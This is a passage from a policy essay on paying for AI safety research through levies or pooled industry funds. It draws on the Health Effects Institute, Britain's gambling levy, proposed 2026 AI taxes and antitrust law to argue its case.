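The team calculated a relative risk of death of 1.28 for the six cities, compared with the original 1.26, and 1.18 for the American Cancer Society data, compared with 1.17. In further tests of the American Cancer Society data, the link between fine particles and deaths weakened when the team allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities or for sulfur dioxide, another pollutant. In the six cities, the link weakened substantially but remained positive when the team included the general decline in pollution during the study. The reviewers warned that no single study of this kind could prove that pollution caused the deaths.

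Vehicle makers had thus helped pay for an institute whose work supported the evidence behind stricter pollution limits. This is one case, and HEI itself wrote the account of the procedure, but the published report includes results that each side could have used against the other and that would have been easy to leave out.

### What carries over to AI

HEI's most useful lesson for AI may be how to check confidential evidence. When a report is heavily redacted, as METR's on Anthropic was, a panel could choose a second team to examine the same material under the same confidentiality terms and report whether it reached the same conclusion. Readers still wouldn't see the evidence, but they would have two independent judgements of it.

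HEI had an advantage that an AI fund might lack. The disputed data belonged to Harvard and the American Cancer Society, which wanted the reanalysis. In AI, the companies paying for the research would usually also own the data. An AI levy would need a separate legal right of access. Without it, researchers could have £24 million a year to spend but only ordinary customer accounts to work with.

Balance between funders matters too. The EPA and the vehicle makers, which jointly funded HEI, had different interests in its air pollution research, so each had a reason to object if the other tried to interfere. AI companies compete for customers, but they share an interest in avoiding expensive rules. A fund paid for only by AI companies would therefore be less balanced than HEI, even if five or six rivals contributed equally. Public money would help, and so might contributions from insurers, who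 lose money when AI systems cause accidents.

Joint funding can end, though. The Health Effects Institute is now looking for more sponsors, and an institute that gets half its money from a government agency shares that agency's political risks. A levy would be steadier, because companies could not withdraw their contributions.

AI companies with a combined revenue of $100 billion would pay $1.1 billion a year under a levy at the British rate for online gambling. If all of it went to safety research, it would be more than half of what the main philanthropic funders expect to give in 2026. To limit crowding out, the body distributing the money should favor work that companies have little reason to do.

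Revenue is a flawed basis for an AI levy because a company can use a dangerous model internally for months before selling access to it, whereas a casino can't harm gamblers before it opens. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2, for example, would have added nothing directly to a levy on sales. A charge on computing power would cover such models, although computing power would be harder to measure than revenue.

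### AI taxes proposed in 2026

Politicians have proposed several large taxes on AI, but safety research is not among the main purposes of the best-known bills. Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would use new taxes on AI and digital advertising to pay for worker programs and higher unemployment benefits (Bramwell 2026, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*). Another bill would tax tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, to fund housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*).

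Senator Bernie Sanders made the most far-reaching proposal. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) describes a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, with the shares going to a sovereign wealth fund. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) says the fund would pay dividends and support housing and "other public needs". That phrase could cover safety research but doesn't reserve any money for it.

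The Sanders plan would also give the public a very large stake in the companies' success. If the fund took half of Anthropic at its November valuation of $1.5 trillion, a safety study that lowered the share price by 1% would cost the fund $7.5 billion. The government might still welcome the study, since it would also have to deal with the harm, but its conflict of interest would be far greater than Britain's from investing in AI companies.

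Ramzanali's list of 34 possible taxes covers data centers, chips, data, AI products and automation. Its stated aims include making data centers bear the costs they impose on communities and discouraging layoffs. These are reasonable aims, and senators will probably find unemployment benefits easier to explain to voters than research on deceptive models. But reserving 1% of a tax that raises $50 billion a year would provide $500 million a year for safety research, so supporters of that research could ask for a small share of another tax's revenue instead of trying to pass their own tax.

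### Antitrust law

Companies that pool money also have to comply with competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide markets, whatever the reasons for them. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

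A fund that only gives grants would probably fall under the rule of reason. The legal risk comes from other agreements the companies might make alongside it. Felstead thinks a court could treat a promise not to undercut one another on price as price fixing, even if the companies made it so that they could afford safety research. An agreement that each company would spend a third of its budget on safety is harder to classify. A rival or customer might argue that its real effect was to limit the development of new products.

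Agreements to act on a fund's findings carry even more antitrust risk. Suppose companies hired a common auditor and promised that they would all pause certain research if one company's model failed a test. Felstead warns that this could look like an agreement to restrict output, although an independent auditor and objective tests would help the companies defend it. If a law ordered the pause, there would be no antitrust violation.

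The same reasoning favors a statutory levy, since companies that pay a tax are not making an agreement with one another. For a voluntary pool, officials could publish guidance on what they would allow. Anthropic asked for such guidance in 2024, the year the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their joint guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Guidance would make it harder for a company to use antitrust law as an excuse for refusing to contribute, though some risk would remain because state attorneys general and private parties can also sue.

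### Small companies and companies that move

A levy needn't cost small companies much. Britain charges lower rates to smaller and less harmful kinds of gambling and doesn't collect payments below £10. An AI levy could exempt each company's first $500 million of revenue, the threshold that the Great American AI Act draft used for its duties. At a rate of 1.1%, a company with $600 million in revenue would pay $1.1 million, and one with $50 billion would pay $544.5 million. Charging only the revenue above the threshold also avoids a sudden bill of $5.5 million for a company that grows from $499 million to $501 million.

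Minimum spending rules would be harder on small developers, because a start-up with 30 engineers may not have enough useful safety work for ten of them. Such a company could reasonably pay into a common fund instead.

A company's threat to move abroad is weaker against a levy on sales than against a rule on research spending. An online gambling company needs a British licence to serve British customers, and it owes the levy wherever its head office is. An AI company that moved from San Francisco to Singapore could still owe a levy on its American sales. It could escape an American rule on research spending more easily by moving its laboratories.

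Unlicensed sellers are a more serious problem. The Gambling Commission expects new legal powers against illegal gambling websites because some operators ignore licensing. In AI, a customer could avoid a levy by downloading an open-weight model and running it without paying the developer. Few people would have a reason to switch over a levy of about 1%, but more might at 20%.

### Starting before the law arrives

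Three of the four arrangements need legislation, which has been slow. Even Britain, which had held the power to charge a gambling levy since 2005, took two years to introduce one after the government decided to. Ministers published their plan in April 2023, consulted the public that autumn and started the levy in April 2025. American legislators could save time by putting a levy power into one of the frontier AI bills now and setting the rate later.

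Until Congress passes a statutory levy, the six signatories of the White House accord could pay future audit fees into a voluntary fund that assigns their auditors. They could commit to five years of payments whatever the auditors find. The contract should say that the levy will replace the fund once Congress passes it. Without such a clause, a voluntary scheme can become a reason to delay the law, and most of the experts may have taken the industry's money by the time the law passes.
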